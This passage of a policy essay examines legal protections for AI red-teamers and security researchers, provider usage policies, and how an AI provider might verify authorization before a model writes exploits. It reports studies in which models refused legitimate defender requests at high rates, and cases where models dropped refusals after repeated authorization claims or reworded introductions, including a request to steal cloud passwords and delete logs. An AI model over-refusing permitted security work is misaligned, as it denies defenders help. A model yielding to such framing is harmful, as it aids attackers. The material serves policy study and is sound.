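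A client or manufacturer could instead confirm privately that a researcher reported a serious flaw and handled it well, without describing the flaw. This takes longer than looking up a name in a public catalog, and some clients will refuse to do it. A provider that wants to treat these researchers fairly therefore also has to accept other evidence, such as an employer's reference or a professional certificate.

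## Are people who test AI models themselves protected?

Usage policies also affect researchers who test the AI models themselves. A sociologist might want to know whether a model scores a job application lower when the name on it suggests the applicant is Black. She sends the model the same application a few thousand times under different names and compares the scores. She doesn't need an exploit or access to anyone else's server, but the provider may object to the number of requests or to the test itself. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, ban "unsolicited safety testing".

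Some testers look for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that shows one customer another customer's conversations. The copyright exemption and the Justice Department's charging policy can cover this work, since both concern a "security flaw or vulnerability". It is much less clear whether they cover the sociologist. A biased score is a flaw, but it doesn't let an outsider do anything the model's owner meant to prevent. The same doubt applies to much red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output.

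### The proposed exemption for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the U.S. Copyright Office to let people bypass the access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. He proposed no regulatory text and didn't take part in the hearing. HackerOne, the policy firm OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, took up his idea and widened it to cover research on other harmful output, such as sexual images and copyright infringement. A group of academics joined them and suggested the name "trustworthiness research".

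The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) contains the full proposed text, which follows the security exemption almost clause by clause. The proposal covers people who test an AI system in good faith for bias, discrimination, infringement or other harmful output. It keeps the condition on avoiding harm, but researchers would have to use their findings primarily to make the system more trustworthy. It also drops the word "correction" from the security exemption, presumably because outsiders can't retrain a company's model.

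The Council also kept the old access condition, which requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission. This would have excluded the sociologist, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the provider hasn't agreed to her test. If it had agreed, she wouldn't need an exemption.

Most of the researchers' evidence concerned lost accounts. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen had reported that the image generator Midjourney readily produced copyrighted images. Midjourney banned Southen, who opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, along with his subscription fees. The company also added a warning about legal action to its terms. Deng and colleagues tested the safeguards of several chatbots for *Masterkey* (2024) but left Baidu's Ernie out of their main study, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts.

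In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, testified that researchers feared liability for breaking terms of service, getting around safeguards or opening new accounts after a ban. More than 350 researchers had signed an open letter asking for better protection.

The opponents included the film, music and video game industries, the licensors of DVD and Blu-ray locks, and ACT, a trade group for app makers. Steven Englund, who represented the entertainment industries, warned that an exemption for all AI systems would cover streaming services, fraud detection and self-driving cars. He also defended limits on requests and accounts as a way to ration scarce computing power. Morgan Reed of ACT said that a tester who doesn't warn the company in advance is "a potentially malicious hacker", and that the company should block that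 person.

Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council replied that an exemption wouldn't stop any company from suspending accounts. He was right about the law, but this was also the main weakness of the researchers' case, because their best evidence was about suspended accounts, which the exemption wouldn't have restored. The opponents made the same point when they argued that the real obstacle was terms of use, which the Copyright Office can't change.

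The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the researchers, writing in April 2024 that good-faith research on harmful AI output should be exempt, as security research already was. It thought the existing exemption covered many tests of a model's security but perhaps not tests for bias. Senator Mark Warner also wanted to extend that exemption to research on safety flaws, including bias, provided the research showed clear signs of good faith.

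NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, drafted its own exemption. It dropped the condition on ownership and permission because most of the research took place without the owner's permission. As a fallback, it asked the Register to interpret the security exemption as covering at least some of this research.

### Why the Register refused

The Register recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed her advice. She called the research valuable and thought it probably didn't infringe copyright. She considered only generative AI systems that companies offer as online services, because the evidence was about those. For these systems, the supporters had to show that Section 1201 was what hindered the researchers, and she found that they hadn't.

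One reason was that the provider controls its own service. Even with an exemption, a provider could ban the sociologist, limit her requests or change the model halfway through her study. The academics had themselves supported this finding when they wrote that the "risk of losing account access by itself may dissuade researchers", according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

The Register also found that the researchers were probably not bypassing access controls. Under Section 1201, a measure controls access to a work if it ordinarily requires people to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. The table compares her findings with the NTIA's.

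| Barrier | Register | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, including a new account after a ban | Using a valid login does not break a lock | Agreed |
| Limits on the number of requests | Probably not an access control | Agreed |
| Safeguards that block prompts or answers | Probably not an access control, and the prompts in the record did not break one | Disagreed about prompts that reveal a model's hidden instructions |

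A login system is a typical access control, so someone who hacks into it may well violate Section 1201. But the sociologist logs in with her own valid password. She may have promised not to test the model, but most federal trial courts that have considered the question don't treat misusing a valid password as circumventing an access control. Request limits only restrict how many requests users can send, without requiring them to enter any information. Safeguards affect which answers the model gives, but any customer can still send it prompts, and the system processes a tester's prompts like anyone else's.

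NTIA warned that if opening a new account after a suspension counted as breaking a digital lock, everyday disputes between websites and their users could become copyright cases, and possibly criminal ones. But it thought a researcher would break a lock by getting a model to reveal instructions that its developer had trained it to keep secret. This view has some force, because the instructions are text that somebody wrote and wanted to hide. The Register thought that even prompting a model to reveal them was unlikely to count as breaking a lock, at least on the evidence before her.

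She added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar tests outside its terms were illegal. She also had "significant reservations" about the NTIA's version, which would have applied mainly to servers that researchers had no legal right to use. She noted that heavy testing costs the provider money and might make it harder to offer free or cheap services.

### What the refusal left unsolved

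The finding about accounts seems sound. Midjourney used its control of its service to ban Southen repeatedly, and there was no evidence that it had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim for opening new accounts. An exemption would not have restored his access or his money.

The Register's treatment of researchers' legal fears is more open to question. She wanted concrete examples of research dropped because of Section 1201, but abandoned projects leave little evidence. The NTIA pointed out that in 2021 she had accepted that Section 1201 could deter security research that other laws also restricted, because its penalties could be much heavier. Still, the supporters could have offered better evidence. In 2021 Halderman had described a colleague who was discouraged from a particular project, and the Register found nothing as specific in 2024.

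Although researchers lost, the Register largely confirmed that common testing methods don't violate Section 1201, as the Hacking Policy Council had asked the Copyright Office to do. In a post for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Geiger and Tanvi Chopra wrote that if a company threatens a researcher under Section 1201, the researcher may now have grounds to call the threat baseless. They also warned that the law probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. The Register's findings rest on a thin record, and a court could disagree with them.

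The refusal also did not change liability under the CFAA. If the sociologist opened a second account after a ban, she might be safe from a copyright claim but still risk a charge of unauthorized access, because the provider had clearly withdrawn its permission. The Justice Department's protection for good-faith research may not help her, because it covers only security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said the protection's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

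Above all, the provider can still close her account. She could avoid this risk by testing an open-weight model on her own computer. Longpre and his co-authors, quoted in The Register, found that independent testing concentrated on Meta's downloadable models for this reason. But if employers screen applicants with a different model that runs only on its provider's servers, a study of Meta's model won't show whether those applicants get fair scores.

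### Two promises from providers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Longpre and more than twenty co-authors, proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed established rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend the accounts of researchers who followed those rules. The paper starts from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research and extends it beyond security to any model behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids.

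The second promise matters because the first wouldn't have kept Southen's accounts open. It is also harder for a company to make. A provider loses little by giving up claims under Section 1201, since the 2024 rulemaking produced no evidence that AI providers had used the law to deter testers. But closing accounts is a provider's main defense against people who want a model's help with a crime, and some of them would claim to be researchers.

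The authors therefore wanted someone other than the provider to help decide who qualifies. A university could vouch for researchers, or independent reviewers could consider their applications and appeals. This would reduce the provider's power to choose its own critics, though it would probably help the sociologist more than a hobbyist who has no university to vouch for them.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* compared seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. In a talk about the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said some researchers also worried about their chances of getting a job at the companies they tested. Companies gave explicit permission only through programs whose members they selected, which he thought made the research less representative.

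Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the argument to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They noted that Congress encourages companies to pay for and protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. A law could bind companies that would never make the promises voluntarily, but it would need a definition of good-faith AI research, which the 2024 rulemaking did not produce.

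### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized and agrees not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized research. The promise covers testing for safety problems and unintended output, so it could protect the sociologist where HackerOne's earlier safe harbor for security research might not.

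It applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model. The bank can authorize tests of its chatbot, but it can't promise that the model's developer will accept them. A researcher with the bank's permission might still get into trouble with the developer, whose safeguards she was also testing.

Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, a researcher's protection should not depend on whether she accepted particular terms when she sent her report. An organization also can't withdraw the protection over a later disagreement, unless there is clear evidence of bad faith. This helps a researcher whose findings are more embarrassing than the company expected. HackerOne's listed commitments do not include keeping her account open, although an exemption from the terms of service would make closing it harder to justify.

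The safe harbor for AI applies only if a company chooses it, unlike the one for security research. To turn it off later, the company has to ask its contact at HackerOne. Adopting it doesn't change which systems or flaws a program covers, so a company can display the safe harbor's badge while leaving its most important model out of the program.

It is hard to say how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop named any adopters. The announcement listed well-known customers, including Anthropic and General Motors, but only as users of HackerOne's platform. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty program, the AI safe harbor field is blank, which doesn't show whether Anthropic has adopted it.

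### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in the company's websites and other systems, such as a bug that gives users privileges they shouldn't have. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of the models' answers. Anthropic welcomes reports about harmful output and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at a separate email address. The sociologist could send her results there, but the policy's safe harbor would not clearly protect the tests that produced them.

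Researchers may look for technical flaws solely to report them, and may use a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists. They may not keep data, enter other people's accounts or demand payment as a condition of reporting. They must also wait for written notice before they publish. Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing and supports researchers' right to publish, but the policy sets no deadline for that notice, unlike the Belgian rules, which have a 90-day limit.

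Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith and followed the policy, though it says it will generally presume good faith if the researcher meets the listed conditions. In its safe harbor, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort, but it makes no promise about their accounts. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws that researchers have already reported, which gives them some protection.

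Anthropic repeated these clauses in its bug bounty terms of May 7, 2026, and kept jailbreaks and harmful content outside the program. The bounty runs on HackerOne, but the discretion clause conflicts with HackerOne's guidance that an organization should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. Companies often include such clauses to avoid being bound by a promise they might regret. That is understandable when the other party may be an extortionist, but it also lets the company interpret its promise to an honest researcher as it likes.

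OpenAI says on its disclosure page that it values the input of "hackers acting in good faith" and refers them to its bug bounty rules. It also runs a network of outside red-teamers who test its models. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members by application, commissions and assigns their work at its own discretion, and that some work only five to ten hours a year. An invited tester has permission, but OpenAI chooses what she tests. The sociologist chose her own question, but because nobody invited her, she may be breaking the ban on unsolicited safety testing.

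### The provider as witness and judge

When a user asks for the web-server exploit, the provider can't see who owns the server, whether the owner agreed to a test or how the user will carry it out. The provider knows nearly all of this when someone tests its own model. It owns the system, decides who may test it and can keep every prompt and answer. It can also check its logs to see whether a tester reached another customer's data, and it receives any flaw reports the tester submits. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to use a HackerOne email address for new accounts and add their username to each request, so it can tell their traffic from an attacker's.

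A user's purpose is still hard to tell from their messages. A researcher who asks two hundred times for dangerous instructions, to measure how often the model refuses, may send the same messages as someone who wants the instructions. She could file a study plan beforehand for the provider to compare with what she does, but then the provider would know which questions were coming and could adjust the model before she started. The Hacking Policy Council argued in the rulemaking that requiring researchers to get the owner's approval would make testing less independent.

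The greater difficulty is that the provider has a stake in the result. If the sociologist shows that its model marks down Black applicants, the provider may lose customers or face lawsuits. The same company decides whether her test broke the rules, whether she acted in good faith and whether she keeps her account. Its staff may judge her fairly, but she has no way to check. Midjourney's ban, for example, followed a report that made the company look bad, but the tests had also produced copyrighted images, which gave the company another reason to object. An outsider can't tell whether the bad publicity or the images mattered more.

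Under the legal rules, the company that objects to the research mostly doesn't get to rule on it. If a carmaker accuses a researcher of unlawfully breaking a digital lock, a judge decides whether the exemption protects her. A Belgian company can ask for more time before a researcher publishes, but a public agency decides whether to grant it. Neither company can end the research simply by closing an account.

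Disputes between researchers and companies are common even over ordinary bugs. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites earlier research in which bug hunters complained of slow replies and arguments over how serious a flaw was. Disputes about bias are likely to be worse, because the two sides may not agree that the result is a flaw.

A provider could reduce the conflict by letting someone outside the company review account suspensions, with the power to restore access. The review would come after the suspension, because the provider may have to act within minutes in case a real criminal is collecting dangerous answers. These cases should be easier to resolve than most disputes about security research because the provider can supply a nearly complete record of the test, and the researcher can supply her study plan and results.

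Choosing the reviewer is harder. Researchers may doubt the independence of a reviewer whom the provider selects and pays. A bounty platform has experience with such disputes, but the companies are its customers. A university panel would have less reason to favor the provider, though it might be too lenient toward other academics. Any reviewer would need to see confidential prompts and some details of the provider's safeguards, and providers will want both kept strictly secret.

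## Which legal criteria can a usage policy apply, and with what errors?

An AI provider has nearly complete records when someone tests its own model, but it knows much less when someone asks for an exploit to use elsewhere. It therefore needs observable criteria, meaning ones it can verify from how the model is used or from an independent source. Only some of the legal criteria qualify, and even those would allow some malicious users and refuse some honest ones.

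### Four groups of criteria

The table sorts the criteria from the legal definitions and the providers' policies by how a provider could learn whether a user meets them.

| How the provider can know | Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in use | No banned act, such as building a flooding tool | The request usually describes the act |
| Visible in use | No announced intent to harm | The user has written it down |
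| Visible in use | Testing on an isolated machine that the provider supplies | The provider controls the machine and its connections |
| Visible in use | Staying within the agreed addresses and dates | The provider can compare each command with a list, if its model runs the test |
| Visible in use | A careful manner of testing | The provider can read the commands, if its model runs the test |
| Provable from outside | Identity | An official document or business register confirms it |
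| Provable from outside | Control of the target | The user can change a record that outsiders can't |
| Provable from outside | The owner's authorization | The owner can publish a bounty scope or a code |
| Provable from outside | A record of reporting flaws | The recipients have credited the user in public |
| Attestation only | Lawful acquisition of the device | A receipt doesn't show which machine the user will test |
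| Attestation only | Access "solely" for research | Nobody else can see the user's purpose |
| Attestation only | Compliance with all applicable law | It depends on facts and places the provider never sees |
| Attestation only | A safe set-up on the user's own machines | The provider can't inspect them |
| Afterwards only | Findings used "primarily" for security | The use hasn't happened yet |
| Afterwards only | A report to someone who can fix the flaw | The user has found nothing to report yet |
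| Afterwards only | No actual damage | The victim finds out first, if anyone does |

Most of the legal definition of good-faith research is in the lower half of the table. When the model only writes the code, judging whether the work stays in scope and is done carefully also depends on the user's word.

A criterion can be easy to check and still say little about honesty. A passport proves who someone is, but thieves have passports too.

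The text of a request can show how much of an attack the model would carry out, which is not a legal criterion. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) had security experts rate requests while ignoring any stated purpose. They classed a request to scan private code for common web flaws as a minimal contribution to an attack. Adding a request to write an exploit made the contribution meaningful, and asking the model to find vulnerable machines and attack them made it nearly complete. The framework also includes the possible harm, the skill involved, the benefit to defenders and how often honest users make such requests, which a provider could estimate from its own records. But the ratings are expert judgments, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker can split a dangerous request into several that each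 look minor.

### One request from four people

Suppose a manufacturer publishes a notice about a flaw in its routers' settings page, and four people each paste the notice into a conversation with an AI model and ask for a working exploit. The first owns an old router at home and wonders whether it is safe. The second is a bug bounty hunter looking at a company whose public program covers its office routers. The third is a tester hired by an insurance firm, and the fourth is a stranger who has found the address of a hospital's router.

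| Criterion | Router owner | Bounty hunter | Hired tester | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the request | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| States a good purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, falsely |
| Can show identification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps stolen |
| Owns such a router | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Can buy one |
| Has public credit for past reports | Probably not | Probably | Perhaps, if clients allow it | Possibly |
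| Target's owner has agreed in a way the provider can check | No | Yes, in the program's scope | Yes, if the client publishes a code | No |

Only the owner's agreement clearly separates the hunter and the tester from the stranger. It doesn't separate the woman with the old router from the stranger, although her test is the safest of the four, because a home router usually has no public record where she could place a code. An isolated copy of the router's software would suit her better, if the provider can run one, since she only wants to know whether her version is vulnerable.

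If the model only provides code, a usage policy cannot rely on the system owner's agreement to distinguish a bug bounty hunter from an attacker. The attacker can name the same company as his target, cite its public bounty program, and then use the code against a hospital.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) compares how models at different access levels responded to the same request for an exploit of a published flaw in React Server Components, a toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary account, the system either flagged the conversation or offered safer help, such as a program that checks which version is installed. For a verified defender, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. A second request was to run a harmless command on a live website through the exploit. The verified defender's model declined,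 but the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built a program for the attack and tried it on the practice server.

The answer depended on the user's account. The published example shows no evidence that the website's owner had agreed to an attack, so approval of the user apparently took the place of the owner's permission. OpenAI wrote that expanding access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. An identity check addresses only the first of these.

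### The cost of a stricter rule

A calculation with invented figures shows how the errors trade off. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests for exploits, of which 200 are unauthorized. It could help everyone, only those who claim authorization, or only those who prove they control the target. Assume that 95% of authorized users and 90% of unauthorized ones claim authorization, and that 60% of authorized users and 5% of unauthorized ones can supply the proof.

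| Rule | Honest users helped | Dishonest users helped | Unauthorized share of those helped | Honest users turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 9,800 | 200 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Require a statement | 9,310 | 180 | 1.9% | 490 |
| Require proof of control | 5,880 | 10 | 0.17% | 3,920 |

The statement barely changes the share of unauthorized requests because dishonest users make it nearly as often as honest ones. Proof of control cuts the share to less than a tenth, since honest users are twelve times as likely to be able to supply it.

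Requiring proof rather than the statement turns away 3,430 more honest users and stops 170 more dishonest ones, or about 20 honest users for each dishonest one. The stricter rule is therefore better only if wrongly helping one dishonest user does more than about 20 times as much damage as wrongly refusing one honest user.

On these figures, requiring a bare statement is never the best choice. Compared with helping everyone, it turns away 490 honest users to stop 20 dishonest ones, or 24.5 honest users for each dishonest one. It is therefore better than helping everyone only if a wrongful pass does more than 24.5 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and at that ratio requiring proof is better still. This comparison leaves out the statement's value as a record, or as a promise the provider could sue over if the user broke it.

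The break-even point depends on how common unauthorized requests are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 requests were unauthorized, requiring proof would be better than accepting a statement once a wrongful pass did 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If only ten were unauthorized, a wrongful pass would have to do about 411 times as much harm. No provider has published its share of unauthorized requests, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closest to reality.

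The damage also varies by request. An exploit for an old flaw that nearly everyone has fixed may not justify a strict rule, but one that would shut down hospitals easily could. Repeated attempts weaken a strict rule. If a dishonest user has a 5% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, he has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its verification program reapply after seven days, which is fair to honest people who forgot a document but also gives dishonest applicants more chances to pass.

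### Studies of wrongful refusal

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of how often models refuse honest defenders. It used 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs.

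The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, compared with 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorization and 28.7% of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat claims of authorization as a sign of a trick, because attackers often make them.

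This evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages. The published rates imply that only about ten requests combined an attack word with a mention of authorization, so the 50.0% refusal rate probably means five refusals where three would have been typical. The search for authorization also counted phrases like "our network" and "competition", which don't claim permission. The automatic detector overcounted refusals too, labeling 50% of a sample of 200 answers as refusals, while human readers labeled 35%.

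In another test, refused requests were rewritten to remove the authorization language, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. But in the paper's printed example, the rewrite changed other wording too, and a model may answer a request it previously refused even when the wording is unchanged.

Agents have produced different results. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 400 times on a task described as authorized penetration testing. Whenever a model refused, it stopped refusing after the software repeated once that the work was authorized. The paper doesn't report a comparison without the authorization claim, so the models might have cooperated anyway.

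*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) tested two downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM, on 78 tasks that involved attacking web applications with known flaws. It then repeated the tasks with an opening sentence saying that the test was authorized and isolated and that the tester owned the targets. DeepSeek's successes rose from 17 to 24, while GLM's fell from 23 to 21. Chance could explain either change. The comparison can't isolate the effect of claiming authorization, because the added sentence made several claims at once and the study measured task success rather than refusals.

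These studies show that the effect of claiming permission on a model varies, but none compared true claims with false ones, so they don't show how many thieves would get help by lying. The closest evidence comes from Linder and colleagues, who asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and delete the logs. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, so a thief could get help by trying different introductions.

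### What providers report

Providers publish some figures on blocked requests, but no error rate for security work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as security. Most sessions don't involve these subjects, so the average is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for a professional tester. On a help page, Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 and 5.1 for security work to expect "high fallback rates". In a fallback, a less capable model answers instead, which is less of a setback for an honest user than a refusal.

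Anthropic chose to accept many of these errors. In its September 2026 safety report on Fable 5.1, it said it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that its filters would still block some harmless uses. These filters made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic explains that they also check files, search results and stored memories, so content the user never typed can trigger a fallback to a weaker model. A defender who asks for a summary of a report on an attack might be switched to that model because of the report's contents.

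Some wrongly blocked requests have no obvious connection to security. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports an experiment in which Fable 5.1 received lists of forty digits. The system blocked none of the requests when the digits ran together, but blocked 44% as cyber risks when the digits were separated by spaces. The researchers saw no such blocks on two smaller Claude models or in further tests in November.

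Better rules can reduce errors of this kind considerably. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests after the company rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and retrained it. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. A provider could make the same improvement for security requests, but only where the text shows that the work is harmless, so better rules wouldn't help it distinguish the router's owner from the stranger.

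Appeals data might also help estimate error rates. Between July and December 2025, banned users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or about one for every thirty appeals. These figures cover bans of every kind, and they don't show how many honest users never appealed or how many bans reviewers wrongly upheld.

On misuse, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in detail but doesn't give a total. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they can't show how often a check fails. They do show how each kind of proof can fail:

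- **Track record.** A criminal claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.
- **Identity.** An activist hacker ran a month-long campaign on API keys (codes that give a program access to a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his traffic blended in with theirs. Other criminals sent victims to fake verification pages that passed their details on to a real identity check, then took over the verified sessions.
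- **Isolation.** A group in China tested exploits on its own laboratory copies of network equipment, while another part of its operation tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at government organizations. One member had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing at another.

A laboratory that the user controls therefore proves little, and neither does a job in security.

### A model clause

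A usage policy could make access depend only on facts that the provider can see or check:

1. Any user may ask the model to look for flaws in source code, and to write and run exploits on an isolated machine that the provider supplies. Those exploits stay on that machine.
2. The model will run an exploit on another system only if the owner's published testing program covers it, or if the owner has placed a code from the provider in a record that outsiders can't change. The provider will block commands outside the listed systems, methods and dates.
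3. A user may take exploit code away after confirming her identity and showing a record of security work that the provider can check with someone else. Work on the provider's isolated machines also counts.
4. The provider will refuse to build tools for flooding or mass destruction, except on its isolated machines. It will refuse security requests from anyone who has announced an intention to do harm.
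5. If the provider refuses a request, it will name the condition that the user didn't meet, and a person will review the decision if the user asks.

The clause leaves out "good faith", "solely", "primarily" and "applicable law". A provider can keep those words elsewhere in its terms, where they may help it close an account or sue after a crime. But no one would get an exploit by promising to meet those standards. Scale Labs, the research group that published the competition study, similarly recommends that developers build authorization into the system instead of relying on text in a prompt.

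Under this clause, the router's owner could test an isolated copy of its software. The bounty hunter and the hired tester could have the model attack the systems their targets' owners had listed. The stranger could also test an isolated copy, but he couldn't take the exploit away or use the model against the hospital unless he got around another condition.

The first condition would let a thief search stolen source code for flaws. Providers already accept much of this risk, since Anthropic lets ordinary customers scan source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, though requests to generate exploits may trigger a fallback. The third condition is riskier, because a good record doesn't show where the exploit will end up. The criminal who said he had collected two bounties might well have met this condition.

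### Newcomers, privacy and other models

In the calculation, 40% of honest users couldn't prove control of their target. In practice, they would mostly be students, hobbyists, volunteers and people in small firms, while a bank's security team could produce a code the same afternoon. A rule like this could slowly narrow the profession to people who already work for large organizations.

The isolated machines are meant to prevent that by letting a beginner build a record without knowing anyone. But somebody has to pay for them, and OpenAI already requires individuals in its program to have a paid plan. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, suggests having an independent body accredit individual experts. One application might then serve several providers. Accreditation would still favor people who can afford the fees and exams, so providers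 shouldn't make it the only way to get access.

The loss of privacy is harder to repair. To apply the clause, a provider has to know who is testing which company and when, and it may hold details of unfixed flaws, all of which would be very useful to a criminal. Anonymous researchers would have to give their names, and a code in a company's public records could spoil a surprise test. Anthropic already keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, logs any human access to that traffic and says it deletes nearly all of it afterwards. A provider could reduce the danger by recording that a check succeeded and destroying the documents, or by letting an outside body do the check. But it would still need to know which systems were agreed on to confine a test to them.

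Attackers can also switch to a model that doesn't refuse them, an option most defenders lack, according to Cisco's threat research group, Talos. If half of the 170 thieves the strict rule stops got their exploit elsewhere, the rule would turn away about 40 honest users for each attack it prevented. If half of the honest users could also switch, the figure would fall back to 20.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed also tested "abliterated" models, which other people had altered to remove refusals. In three of four main comparisons, the altered model did not do clearly better or worse than the original. In the fourth, altered GLM solved 36 of 120 tasks and the original solved 22, but in results from commercial services on the same tasks, the original did better, by 69 to 56. The researchers identified no refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the original models, although the excerpts left out a lot of text.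 Attackers may gain little from altered models because the originals seldom refuse, which would support Talos's argument.

However, some criminals still work hard to get restricted models. One group that Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. It probably wouldn't have made this effort if a downloadable model had worked just as well. Theft of access to the released models is weaker evidence that downloadable models fall short, because stolen access also gives criminals free computing power and hides who they are.

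The third condition is therefore easiest to justify for exploits that no freely available model can write. Once such a model can write the same exploit, refusing to provide it mainly hurts honest users, and the provider should relax the condition for those exploits. The second condition should stay even then, since a provider shouldn't let its own model break into a hospital's computers just because another company's model could.
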